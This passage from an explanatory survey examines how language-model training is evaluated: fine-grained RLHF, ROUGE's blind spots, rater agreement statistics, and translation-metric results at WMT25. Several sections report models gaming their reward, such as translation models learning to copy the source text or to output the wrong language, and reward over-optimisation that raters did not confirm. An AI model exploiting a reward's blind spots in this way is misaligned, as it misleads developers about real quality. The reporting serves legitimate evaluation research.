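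The version trained without the factuality reward model gave short, direct answers that were often wrong. When asked what it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, it answered about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure covers the whole disaster, including compensation, towing and scrapping. The version trained on all three reward models correctly said what the $2 billion covered, but only after two sentences about the ship and the accident, so a reader in a hurry could well prefer the false answer.

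The goals also conflicted during a single training run. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell and then recovered. Only the factuality reward rose throughout.

### Where the improvement came from

Unlike preference RLHF, fine-grained RLHF gives rewards during the answer, distinguishes kinds of error, and bases its rewards on marked spans and corrections instead of choices between answers. The question-answering experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

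A second experiment in the same paper isolates the timing. GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, continued sentences that tend to provoke offensive text, and an automatic detector called Perspective scored the result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One version of the model received $1-P(y)$ at the end, where $P(y)$ is the toxicity of the whole text $y$. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. For a text of $n$ sentences, with $y_{\le j}$ denoting the first $j$, these rewards add up to

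$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P(y_{\le j-1})-P(y_{\le j})\big]=P(y_{\le 0})-P(y)$$

because every intermediate term cancels. The total differs from the single reward only by a constant, so both versions have the same goal, and the second simply learns sooner which sentence caused the trouble.

The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Text from the model rewarded after each sentence also stayed more fluent, as measured by how well a larger GPT-2 model predicted it. This is good evidence that locating a fault helps training, though the same detector produced both the rewards and the toxicity scores. The experiment doesn't show how much separating the error categories helped in the question-answering task.

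### Weak points in the design

The same 15 workers gave the training feedback and judged the finished models, under the same instructions. This keeps the definition of an error constant, but it also means that fine-grained RLHF was trained on feedback from its own judges. If these workers were unusually strict about background information, for instance, the model could learn their standards and look better to them than to other people. OpenAI addressed this problem for InstructGPT by hiring a second group of raters who had produced no training data. A similar check would have been especially useful here for relevance, because the researchers examined 20 of the reward model's mistakes in that category and all of them involved background information whose relevance was debatable.

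Because raters did not check irrelevant clauses for truth, the factual error rate can miss false statements. If an answer has ten clauses, three of them false, and raters mark two of the false ones as irrelevant, the factual error rate is one in eight, or 12.5%, instead of 30%. Preference RLHF had more relevance errors than SFT, so more of its false statements could have gone uncounted, and its factual improvement may be smaller than it appeared. The automatic factuality score, which covers irrelevant sentences too, also improved, so the uncounted statements are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

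Fine-grained RLHF also received somewhat more tuning. The researchers searched for good training settings for both methods, but they also adjusted fine-grained RLHF's reward weights. Its workers wrote 2,853 corrected answers, which provided information that the preference data lacked. An SFT model trained on those corrections would have been a useful fifth model. If it had performed as well as fine-grained RLHF, developers could have skipped reinforcement learning.

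The last limitation is that the models are old and small. A model with 770 million parameters that learned from 1,000 examples makes many mistakes that current models do not. Wu and colleagues did test ChatGPT, which scored only 40.92 on ROUGE, about nine points below their own models. They found its answers mostly concise and factual but short of the background that ASQA's writers had included. When asked what year the Rams, an American football team, moved to St. Louis, ChatGPT gave the year and how long the team stayed, while the fine-grained model began with the team's founding in Cleveland in 1936. ChatGPT's answer was incomplete by the standards of this data set, but many people would prefer it.

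InstructGPT's results are another reason not to assume that the pattern is general. RLHF more than doubled its rate of made-up information compared with SFT, while Wu and colleagues found that preference RLHF reduced factual errors. One likely reason is that the training raters had different instructions. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first, while Wu and colleagues' raters had the passages beside them and based their preferences on every error they could find. Wu and colleagues' SFT model also made far more factual errors to begin with. The effect of preference training on each kind of error probably depends on the raters' instructions and the starting model as much as on the method.

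### A much smaller error check

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, also trained a model on detailed information about errors, but without reinforcement learning or human marks. Their method, FIGA, starts with a poor answer from Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT improves it with as few edits as possible, guided by a better answer. Training then raises the probability of the words ChatGPT added, lowers the probability of some of those it removed, and ignores those it left unchanged.

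To see which errors this removed, three people examined answers to 20 instructions from before and after training.

| Error | Before FIGA | After FIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 20% | 5% |
| Lack of detail | 35% | 10% |
| Poor structure | 5% | 0% |
| Off-topic or harmful content | 0% | 0% |

With 20 instructions, each answer counts for five percentage points. Inaccurate answers fell from four to one, and answers without enough detail fell from seven to two. The drops are encouraging for a quick check, but a different set of 20 instructions could have given quite different results.

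The check is also limited because it compares FIGA with its own starting model rather than with SFT on the same improved answers, so it cannot show that weighting individual words caused the improvement. The four categories are also the ones ChatGPT used to decide how to improve each answer. None of them covers padding or repetition, the faults that increased under preference RLHF, so a model that had learned to write longer answers would get credit for the added detail without losing any for the padding.

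Guo and colleagues compared FIGA with other methods on overall quality, using 30 different instructions and the majority choice of three people. FIGA won 73% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B and 73% with DPO, but only 57% with SFT, or about 17 of 30. Most of its advantage over the starting model could therefore have come from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on better answers.

### Error-specific rewards since 2023

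Later researchers have mostly reused Wu and colleagues' data and reward models, and have not repeated their human comparison on larger models. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) both address the conflict between relevance, factuality and completeness by combining separately trained models, so that users can adjust the balance without a new training run for every set of weights. This is practical, but it depends on how accurate the three reward models are. Wu and colleagues did not use them to score ChatGPT's answers, because reward models trained on T5-large's answers might not work on those of a very different model.

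*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a newer test of removing the relevance reward. The researchers reproduced FactGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method meant to make answers more factual, with and without the relevance part of its reward. Scores on long answers differed by less than two points, whereas Wu and colleagues saw relevance collapse.

The size of the relevance reward may explain much of the difference. In the reproduction, relevance contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3, so removing it changed little. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, each irrelevant clause lowered the reward by 0.3. The reproduction also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which may have limited how much the answers could change. Including relevance in the reward is apparently not enough if the model can get nearly all of the reward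 without it.

A reward aimed at one kind of fault can also leave overall preference almost unchanged. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on features inside a language model, then had an LLM judge compare its answers with the original model's on 999 prompts. The trained model won 508 comparisons (50.9%) and lost 491. The paper reasonably treats this as a sign that training did not damage general quality, but a gain in one respect could have offset a loss in another. Detecting that would require error counts for both models.

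*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested directly whether a single score for a long answer can reflect a single error. It inserted one false or harmful passage into otherwise unchanged answers to 100 instructions, varying only the passage's position and the answer's length. A reward model should score the altered answer lower wherever the error is. If it misses errors in the middle of long answers, training a model on its scores does little to discourage them there, which strengthens the case for rewarding sentences individually.

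## Why automatic metrics can miss an improvement that raters see

Raters sometimes clearly prefer a newly trained model while its score on an automatic metric hardly moves. The usual explanation is that the metric missed a real improvement. It depends on three premises:

- Raters' judgements track the quality that the researchers care about.
- The metric tracks some other property of the answers.
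- Training raised the quality without changing that other property.

If all three hold, ratings rise and the metric stays flat. But a flat metric doesn't establish any of them. Raters may have liked a confident tone or extra length even though the outputs were no better.

The effects of several changes can also cancel. Treat quality $Q$ and the metric $M$ as weighted sums of an answer's properties $x_i$, such as correctness, coverage and brevity. If training changes each property by $\Delta x_i$, then

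$$\Delta Q=\sum_i v_i\,\Delta x_i,\qquad \Delta M=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

where $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the weights of property $i$ in quality and in the metric. $M$ stays flat if its weights are zero for everything that changed. It also stays flat if better coverage raises the score and the extra length lowers it by the same amount. In that case the metric does respond to coverage, although nobody could tell from the total.

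### What ROUGE-L counts

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, precision is $\ell/m$ and recall is $\ell/n$. The score combines them:

$$F=\frac{2\,(\ell/m)(\ell/n)}{\ell/m+\ell/n}=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference is "Meighen replaced Borden in July 1920", which has six words.

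| Answer | Words | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Borden replaced Meighen in July 1920" (false) | 6 | "replaced … in July 1920" (4 words) | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| "Arthur Meighen became prime minister after Borden retired that summer" (true) | 10 | "Meighen … Borden" (2 words) | 4/16 = 0.25 |

The false answer scores much higher because it reuses the reference's wording. A model that learned to give the true answer instead would score 0.42 lower. The false answer also scores higher on other variants of ROUGE. On ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words in any order, it scores a perfect 1.0 and the true answer scores 0.25. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, the scores are 0.40 and 0.

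In longer answers, even a correction that matches the reference exactly has little effect on the score. If an answer and its reference are 65 words each, and training replaces one wrong name with the right one, the shared sequence grows by one word and the score rises by 2/130, or 1.5 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If this happens in one answer out of four, the average rises by less than 0.4 points, which small changes in phrasing can easily outweigh.

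ROUGE can still separate very bad models from decent ones, because garbled or off-topic text shares few words with any reference. It becomes less useful when all the models write fluent, relevant answers and differ mainly in which facts they get right.

### Summaries that people preferred and ROUGE did not

The summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues is the best-documented case of ratings and ROUGE diverging. It used Reddit posts, with each poster's own short summary as the reference. The researchers kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. They trained supervised models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate the references, then trained RLHF models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on raters' comparisons.

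Before reading the post, raters wrote down what they thought each of the two summaries meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post could miss. They then read the post and recorded their preference on a nine-point scale. In the final evaluation, they compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries.

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The researchers could not afford to train a supervised baseline on an equal amount of paid human writing, so the result does not show that having raters compare summaries was the best use of their time.

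Length explains part of the RLHF models' advantage, because they had learned to write summaries close to the upper length limit. The researchers used a regression much like Arena's style adjustment to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. The RLHF models' win rates against the references fell by about five percentage points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. For that model, length accounted for about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised learning.

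Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger RLHF model received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

ROUGE gave nearly the opposite result from the human raters. At a temperature of zero, which the human evaluation used, the RLHF models scored slightly lower than the supervised models. At higher temperatures the RLHF models outscored them, so the temperature could determine which training method appeared better.

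One of the paper's examples shows how a summary with better coverage can still score lower. The writer of a post is nervous about a first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The supervised model's summary leaves out the nerves and the fact that it is a first date, but it repeats several phrases from the reference summary in order, including "going to the beach". The RLHF model's summary includes both facts and the cycling, in different words. With punctuation ignored, the ROUGE-L score is 0.43 for the supervised summary and 0.33 for the RLHF summary. The researchers chose this example because it is short, and it does not show how often this happens.

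#### Agreement on pairs from one model

The researchers also checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary that a rater preferred. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the result. Random choices would agree with raters 50% of the time.

| Source of both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | 6.7B reward model | Another rater |
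|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B RLHF model | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models and about 50% from the RLHF model. Choosing the longer summary matched raters' preferences more often than ROUGE did on the RLHF pairs.

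These figures do not measure how well ROUGE ranks different models, whose summaries may differ much more than two samples from one model usually do. A metric with small, random errors could be right on only 57% of pairs and still rank two models correctly, because the errors average out over thousands of summaries. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a higher score for familiar wording. The evidence about ranking comes from the models' average ROUGE scores, which were slightly lower for RLHF.

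The drop from 57% to 50% also has a partly innocent explanation, since raters agreed less with one another on the RLHF pairs too. Suppose a shared preference exists for each pair, each rater reports it with probability $p$, and the metric matches it with probability $q$. If all errors are independent, agreement between two raters, $A_{rr}$, and between the metric and a rater, $A_{mr}$, are

$$A_{rr}=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2,\qquad A_{mr}=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

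Agreement between raters above chance halved, from 20.8 points on the 6.7B supervised pairs to 10.4 on the RLHF pairs. The margin $p-\tfrac12$ therefore shrank to $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of its earlier size. If $q$ stayed the same, each metric should have kept 71% of its lead over chance. That predicts 63.9% for the reward model, close to the observed 62.3%, and 54.9% for ROUGE, five points above the observed figure.

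Noisier ratings can thus explain most of the reward model's decline but probably not all of ROUGE's. This estimate is rough because the standard error of the raters' agreement on RLHF pairs was almost six points, and pairs that are hard for people may be hard for a metric too.

### How far the premises hold

Raters plausibly tracked quality in these summaries, because the posts were short enough to read in full and the researchers trained the raters and discussed difficult cases. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This shows a shared standard for a task in which people can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about ratings of long or technical answers, where raters may miss errors.

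Whether a metric tracks something other than quality depends on the metric and on what "quality" means. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) compared several automatic scores with expert ratings of news summaries. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 of the Reddit comparisons, chosen by how much the raters had agreed.

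The table gives Kendall rank correlations for three versions of ROUGE and two of the reward models. A Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two scores put about 53.5% of pairs in the same order, and 0.74 means 87%.

| Quality that experts rated | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Reward model, mixed agreement | Reward model, lowest agreement |
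|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| Factual consistency | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

ROUGE-L was almost unrelated to coherence. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 did reasonably well on factual consistency, better than the reward model trained on a mix of easy and hard comparisons, but that model was far better on relevance. The reward model trained on the comparisons raters disagreed on most was worse than ROUGE-1 on every criterion. A learned score is not always better than a word-overlap score, so a claim that automatic metrics miss quality should specify the metric and the kind of quality.

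Reward models can also detect errors that word-overlap metrics miss. Stiennon and colleagues swapped people's roles in summaries, as in the Meighen and Borden example above, and their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. In another test, people made small edits to improve summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher about 83% of the time, and other people preferred it about 85% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, however, the reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

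The remaining premise, that training leaves the property a metric measures unchanged, also held for ROUGE but not for the error-specific reward models in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. ROUGE scores barely moved, while the reward models' scores broadly followed the human ordering. Fine-grained RLHF was trained to maximize those reward scores, however, so they are not independent evidence of its improvement. A metric built around the errors raters marked can thus detect changes that word overlap misses.

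### When the metric becomes the target

A metric that is a good measure of quality before training may stop being one once a model learns to maximise it. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several models against an earlier version of their reward model. They varied $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, and had raters compare each model's summaries with the reference summaries.

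With light optimisation, raters liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising but the raters' actual preference fell. The amount of optimisation was sensitive to $\beta$. In three of the project's training runs, $\beta$ values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences from the supervised model of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, respectively. To show what severe over-optimisation looks like, the researchers published samples from a model with a divergence of 250.

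Random error in the reward model explains only part of this curve. Let the score be $r=q+e$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is an error, both measured from their averages. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,r$$

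With equal variances, only half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. But quality still rises whenever the score does, so this model predicts a growing gap between the two and no decline in quality. Since raters' preference did decline, the reward model must have made large errors on the kinds of answers that training favoured. Those answers were unlike the ones raters had compared, so the reward model had been trained on few similar examples.

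Tests on artificial summaries revealed some of these errors. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers are not asking for advice, the smaller reward model usually scored a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The phrase was often appropriate in the training data because many of those posts do ask for advice. A model trained hard enough on this reward could learn to end every summary that way.

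ROUGE has the same problem to a greater degree. The researchers compared it with reward models without using reinforcement learning, by sampling up to 2,048 summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of samples $N$ increased, choosing by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but raters' preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with reward models. Beyond that peak, increasing $N$ made the chosen summaries worse.

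### Metric gains that raters do not confirm

Machine translation now offers the clearest examples of metric scores rising when human ratings do not. The leading translation metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and developers use them to filter training data, choose among candidate translations and provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Some need a human reference translation, while quality-estimation metrics need only the source text.

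Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied what happens when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve translations and to evaluate them. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English text, and the researchers used the COMET metric to select one. The table compares the selected translations with the model's ordinary ones.

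| Metric | Ordinary translation | Selected by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (neural) | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| xCOMET with reference (neural) | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT (neural) | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 44.46 | 40.21 |
| chrF (character overlap) | 43.23 | 39.75 |

By an existing rule of thumb, a COMET gain of this size means people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this is an overestimate here. On a different test with human scores, they found that a system using COMET to choose its translations had higher COMET scores than its human scores would suggest. xCOMET, a closely related metric, also rose in the first experiment, so it would be a poor independent check.

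A good translation can differ from the reference, so the falling overlap scores do not prove that the translations became worse. In earlier human evaluations, choosing candidates with a neural metric usually improved translations. The gain here is probably real but smaller than the COMET scores indicate. The distortion was also uneven, since COMET and chrF still agreed on whether the translation had improved for about 63% of the texts.

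#### Blind spots that training finds

Reinforcement learning can exploit a metric's weaknesses more thoroughly than choosing among 20 candidates does. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from MetricX, whose scores run from −25 for the worst translation to 0 for a perfect one. MetricX gave scores near the top of this scale to three faulty versions of an English sentence about gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese: a Korean translation (−2.36), an English paraphrase (−3.08), and a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on their training (−2.05).

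When the researchers trained models on such scores alone, some learned to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it, so they added two checks to the reward. One gives the worst possible score to any output in the wrong language. The other matches words in the source with words in the translation to penalise additions and omissions.

Metrics have different weaknesses. *TAPO*, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems in several languages, uses translation quality as part of its reward. *TAPO* (2026) reports that the model quickly learned to copy the source text when xCOMET was the metric, and that the quality-estimation metric CometKiwi was more robust. In a separate check for the WMT25 translation task, Kocmi and colleagues found that a larger version of CometKiwi gave copied source text an average score of 0.23 and human translations 0.55. A developer could find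 this weakness in an afternoon by scoring copied text before training.

#### The WMT25 rankings

Automatic metrics and raters disagreed in the 2025 WMT competition. The organisers first ranked the systems with five automatic metrics, partly to decide which systems raters should judge. In August, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that had used metrics to choose their translations, and said that human evaluation would replace it.

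Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on xCOMET and an LLM judge, and the organisers' five metrics included a smaller version of xCOMET and two LLM judges with a similar prompt. Human raters judged 16 language pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was statistically tied with the best system in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean. The table gives raters' scores, out of 100, for five of the pairs in which it led the automatic ranking.

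| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine system according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues say that the training signal may explain the discrepancy, and they saw similar drops for other systems, some of which had also used metrics in training or selection. But the competition did not compare the same model before and after training, so it cannot show whether training on xCOMET helped or hurt Shy-hunyuan-MT. Raters still found it the best of the smaller, openly available systems in ten language pairs.

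The Egyptian Arabic result probably has another cause. Raters gave less than 4 points out of 100 to each of the four systems with the best automatic scores among those they judged. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this because developers do not usually specify the expected language. Such a metric would miss the error in any system's output, whether or not the system had been trained using that metric.

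*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) notes a similar mismatch at WMT in 2024, where the systems with the best neural-metric scores were not the ones raters scored highest. The paper argues that accuracy and naturalness trade off, so developers should not expect to get both by maximising one metric.

#### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues propose a statistical correction for metrics that developers have already used for tuning. They take translations from models that were not tuned with the metric and learn to predict its score from several other metrics' scores. For the tuned model, they then replace the metric's score with the prediction. On WMT's 2024 data, the corrected scores matched human rankings better than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction depends on the other metrics being less distorted, which is doubtful if they are closely related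 to the one used for tuning.

Another approach is to compare candidate translations with each other instead of scoring each one separately. The University of Amsterdam's entry for the 2026 competition generated candidates one after another and compared them in a round-robin vote. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports a much higher correlation with human judgements than standard metric-based selection methods achieve.

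### Telling the causes apart

When raters report an improvement and a metric does not, the metric may not be sensitive to the relevant error. Researchers can test for this without training a model by deliberately introducing the error into good answers and checking whether the score falls. For example, reversing two names leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, so ROUGE-1 cannot detect that error in any model's answers, and a larger test set would not help. Researchers then need a different metric or an extra check, such as the language detector that Liu and colleagues added.

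A metric can also lose validity under optimisation, meaning that it agrees with raters on the earlier model's answers but not on the new model's. To test for this, researchers need human judgements of both models' answers so that they can calculate the metric's agreement with raters separately for each. A metric can lose validity even if the developers did not train on it. For example, ROUGE's agreement with raters fell to chance on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF model, which was not trained on ROUGE. When a reward model loses validity, researchers need new human comparisons of the new model's answers. Stiennon and colleagues collected several rounds of these during their project.

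The third possibility is that the metric works but the test prompts are unlike real use. InstructGPT, for example, lost performance on public benchmarks while giving better answers to customers' prompts. The reference answers can also be unsuitable. On a standard collection of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave the first three sentences of each article.

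The researchers read 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed readers had seen the headline, which the data set does not include. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitated these references perfectly would have a high ROUGE score but give many readers a worse summary.

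Test prompts can also be too easy to reveal a difference. For the 2025 translation competition, the organisers used a model to estimate how hard each text was to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts. They had too few literary texts to do the same. In English-to-Chinese translation, the highest score raters gave any system was 98.3 for literary texts and 83.7 for speech, so a better system had much less room to score higher on the literary texts.

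Researchers can check whether the prompts are responsible by asking raters to compare the two models on the benchmark's own prompts. If raters prefer the new model on those prompts too, the problem is more likely to be the metric or its references. If they see no difference, replacing the metric will not reveal an improvement.

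## Rater agreement and statistical strength

A study's finding that raters preferred a new model might not hold with other raters or other prompts. Agreement measures describe how consistently raters judge the same answers. Significance tests estimate how easily chance could have produced the overall result. Agreement can be low even when the result is statistically significant, because raters who disagree about most individual prompts may still favour the same model overall by a wide margin.

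### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. It depends heavily on how common each judgement is. If two raters each call 90% of answers acceptable but pick those answers at random, they will still agree 82% of the time.

Chance-corrected measures allow for this. Fleiss' kappa, a common one, works for any number of raters and categories. Suppose $n$ raters judge each prompt and $n_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$ for prompt $i$. Then

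$$P_i=\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}^2-n}{n(n-1)},\qquad P_e=\sum_j p_j^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_i$ is the share of pairs of raters who agree on prompt $i$, and $\bar P$ is its average over all prompts. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from each category's share $p_j$ of all judgements. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

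In this invented example, three raters compare a new model with a baseline on five prompts.

| Prompt | New model better | Baseline better | Tie | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 of 15 |

Raw agreement is 8/15, or 53%. The three categories' shares are 10/15, 1/15 and 4/15, so chance agreement is 0.44 + 0.004 + 0.07 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.533 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.03. The raters agree barely more often than expected by chance, although they chose the new model ten times and the baseline once.

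Correcting for chance agreement can change which judgements look most reliable. In Wu and colleagues' error-marking experiment, workers agreed on the relevance of 83% of clauses and the completeness of 85% of answers. About half of all clauses had a relevance error and three quarters of answers were incomplete, so chance agreement was roughly 50% for relevance and 62% for completeness. This gives a kappa of about 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for completeness, which makes the relevance judgements look more reliable.

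### Disagreement on prompts, agreement on the result

Kappa can be low even when the overall result is solid because it depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose there are no ties, and let $p_i$ be the probability that a rater prefers the new model on prompt $i$. If raters judge independently, two of them agree on that prompt with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$. Averaging over prompts and subtracting chance agreement leaves

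$$\kappa\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_i$, the new model's overall win rate. If every prompt gives the new model a 60% chance of winning, the variance is zero and so is kappa. But 450 independent judgements would still measure the 60% win rate to within about 4.5 points. Kappa is high when the new model is clearly better on some prompts and clearly worse on others, even if its overall win rate is exactly 50%.

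Agreement also falls when the two answers are close in quality. Gooding and Mansoor give two examples from the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, each judged by 22 people. The votes split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries, and all 22 people chose the same summary in the other pair. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from one RLHF model, and on about 80% of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. As models improve, comparisons become closer, so agreement may fall even if raters are equally careful.

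A low kappa is more worrying when it reflects stable differences between raters, because a different group of raters could reverse the result. Separate win rates for each rater would reveal this problem, which kappa alone can't show.

### Three experts and 150 prompts

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues tested whether a small amount of expert data could teach a model to answer within a particular ethical framework, in this case one grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. Rater agreement was low throughout, but only one of the two main results was in doubt.

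Seven scholars spent about a year on the data. They asked several language models questions, kept the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably, and wrote or approved better answers. This produced about 2,800 SFT examples. Pairing acceptable answers with rejected ones gave about 5,400 preference pairs.

The researchers then trained three models from the same 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They trained the baseline on an existing collection of nearly three million SFT examples and about 190,000 preference pairs. For the second model, they added the new SFT examples, and for the third, they added both the new SFT examples and the new preference pairs. All three models went through SFT and then DPO, so the experiment measures the effect of extra data at each stage, not the effect of adding a stage.

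Three senior scholars judged pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the order within each pair was random. Each scholar judged answers to all 150 prompts in all three comparisons. They could prefer either answer, call a tie if both were good, or choose "both fail" if neither was adequate.

| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Tie | Both fail | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
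| Baseline against added SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 0.183 |
| Baseline against added SFT and preference data | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 0.151 |
| Added SFT data against added SFT and preference data | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 0.036 |

Across all three comparisons, kappa was 0.142. The percentages and kappas imply that two experts agreed about 46% of the time in the first comparison, compared with 34% expected by chance. In the last comparison, between the two new models, they agreed about 30% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, so one expert's judgement on a prompt barely predicted another's.

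For the significance test, the researchers used the majority judgement on each prompt, excluding prompts where the majority chose a tie or "both fail", or where all three experts gave different judgements. The SFT data's advantage over the baseline was significant (p < .001), meaning that if the models were equally good, a lead this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The further advantage from adding preference data was not significant (p = .166). That test was one-sided, counting only results in favour of the added preference data, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

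#### Separate results for each expert

All three experts preferred the model with added SFT data to the baseline, by 35.3% to 7.3%, 58.0% to 14.0%, and 60.7% to 22.0%. That consistency makes the low kappa much less troubling. The experts were less consistent about the two new models.

| Expert | Added SFT data wins | Added SFT and preference data wins | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 29.3% |
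| 2 | 24.0% | 37.3% | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 36.7% | 21.3% | 14.0% |

The paper reports that all three experts favored the same model, but Expert 1 chose the SFT-data model 16 times and the other model 15 times. The apparent benefit of the preference data comes entirely from Experts 2 and 3.

The experts also had different standards for an adequate answer. Expert 1 chose "both fail" in about 30% of judgements in every comparison, while Expert 2 chose it in less than 1% of judgements in the last comparison. Forcing the experts to pick one answer would have hidden this difference and the fact that they found neither answer acceptable in roughly one in seven judgements.

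The experts may also have used "both fail" inconsistently. Experts 2 and 3 together chose it 37 times when comparing the baseline with the third model. The second model often did well on the same prompts, so the researchers suggest that DPO on the new pairs made some answers worse. But in about 18 of those 37 cases, the baseline tied with or beat the second model, although the same expert had just judged the baseline's answer inadequate. If the baseline's answers were the same in both comparisons, some of the apparent failures reflect changes in the expert's judgement.

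#### The experts' other roles

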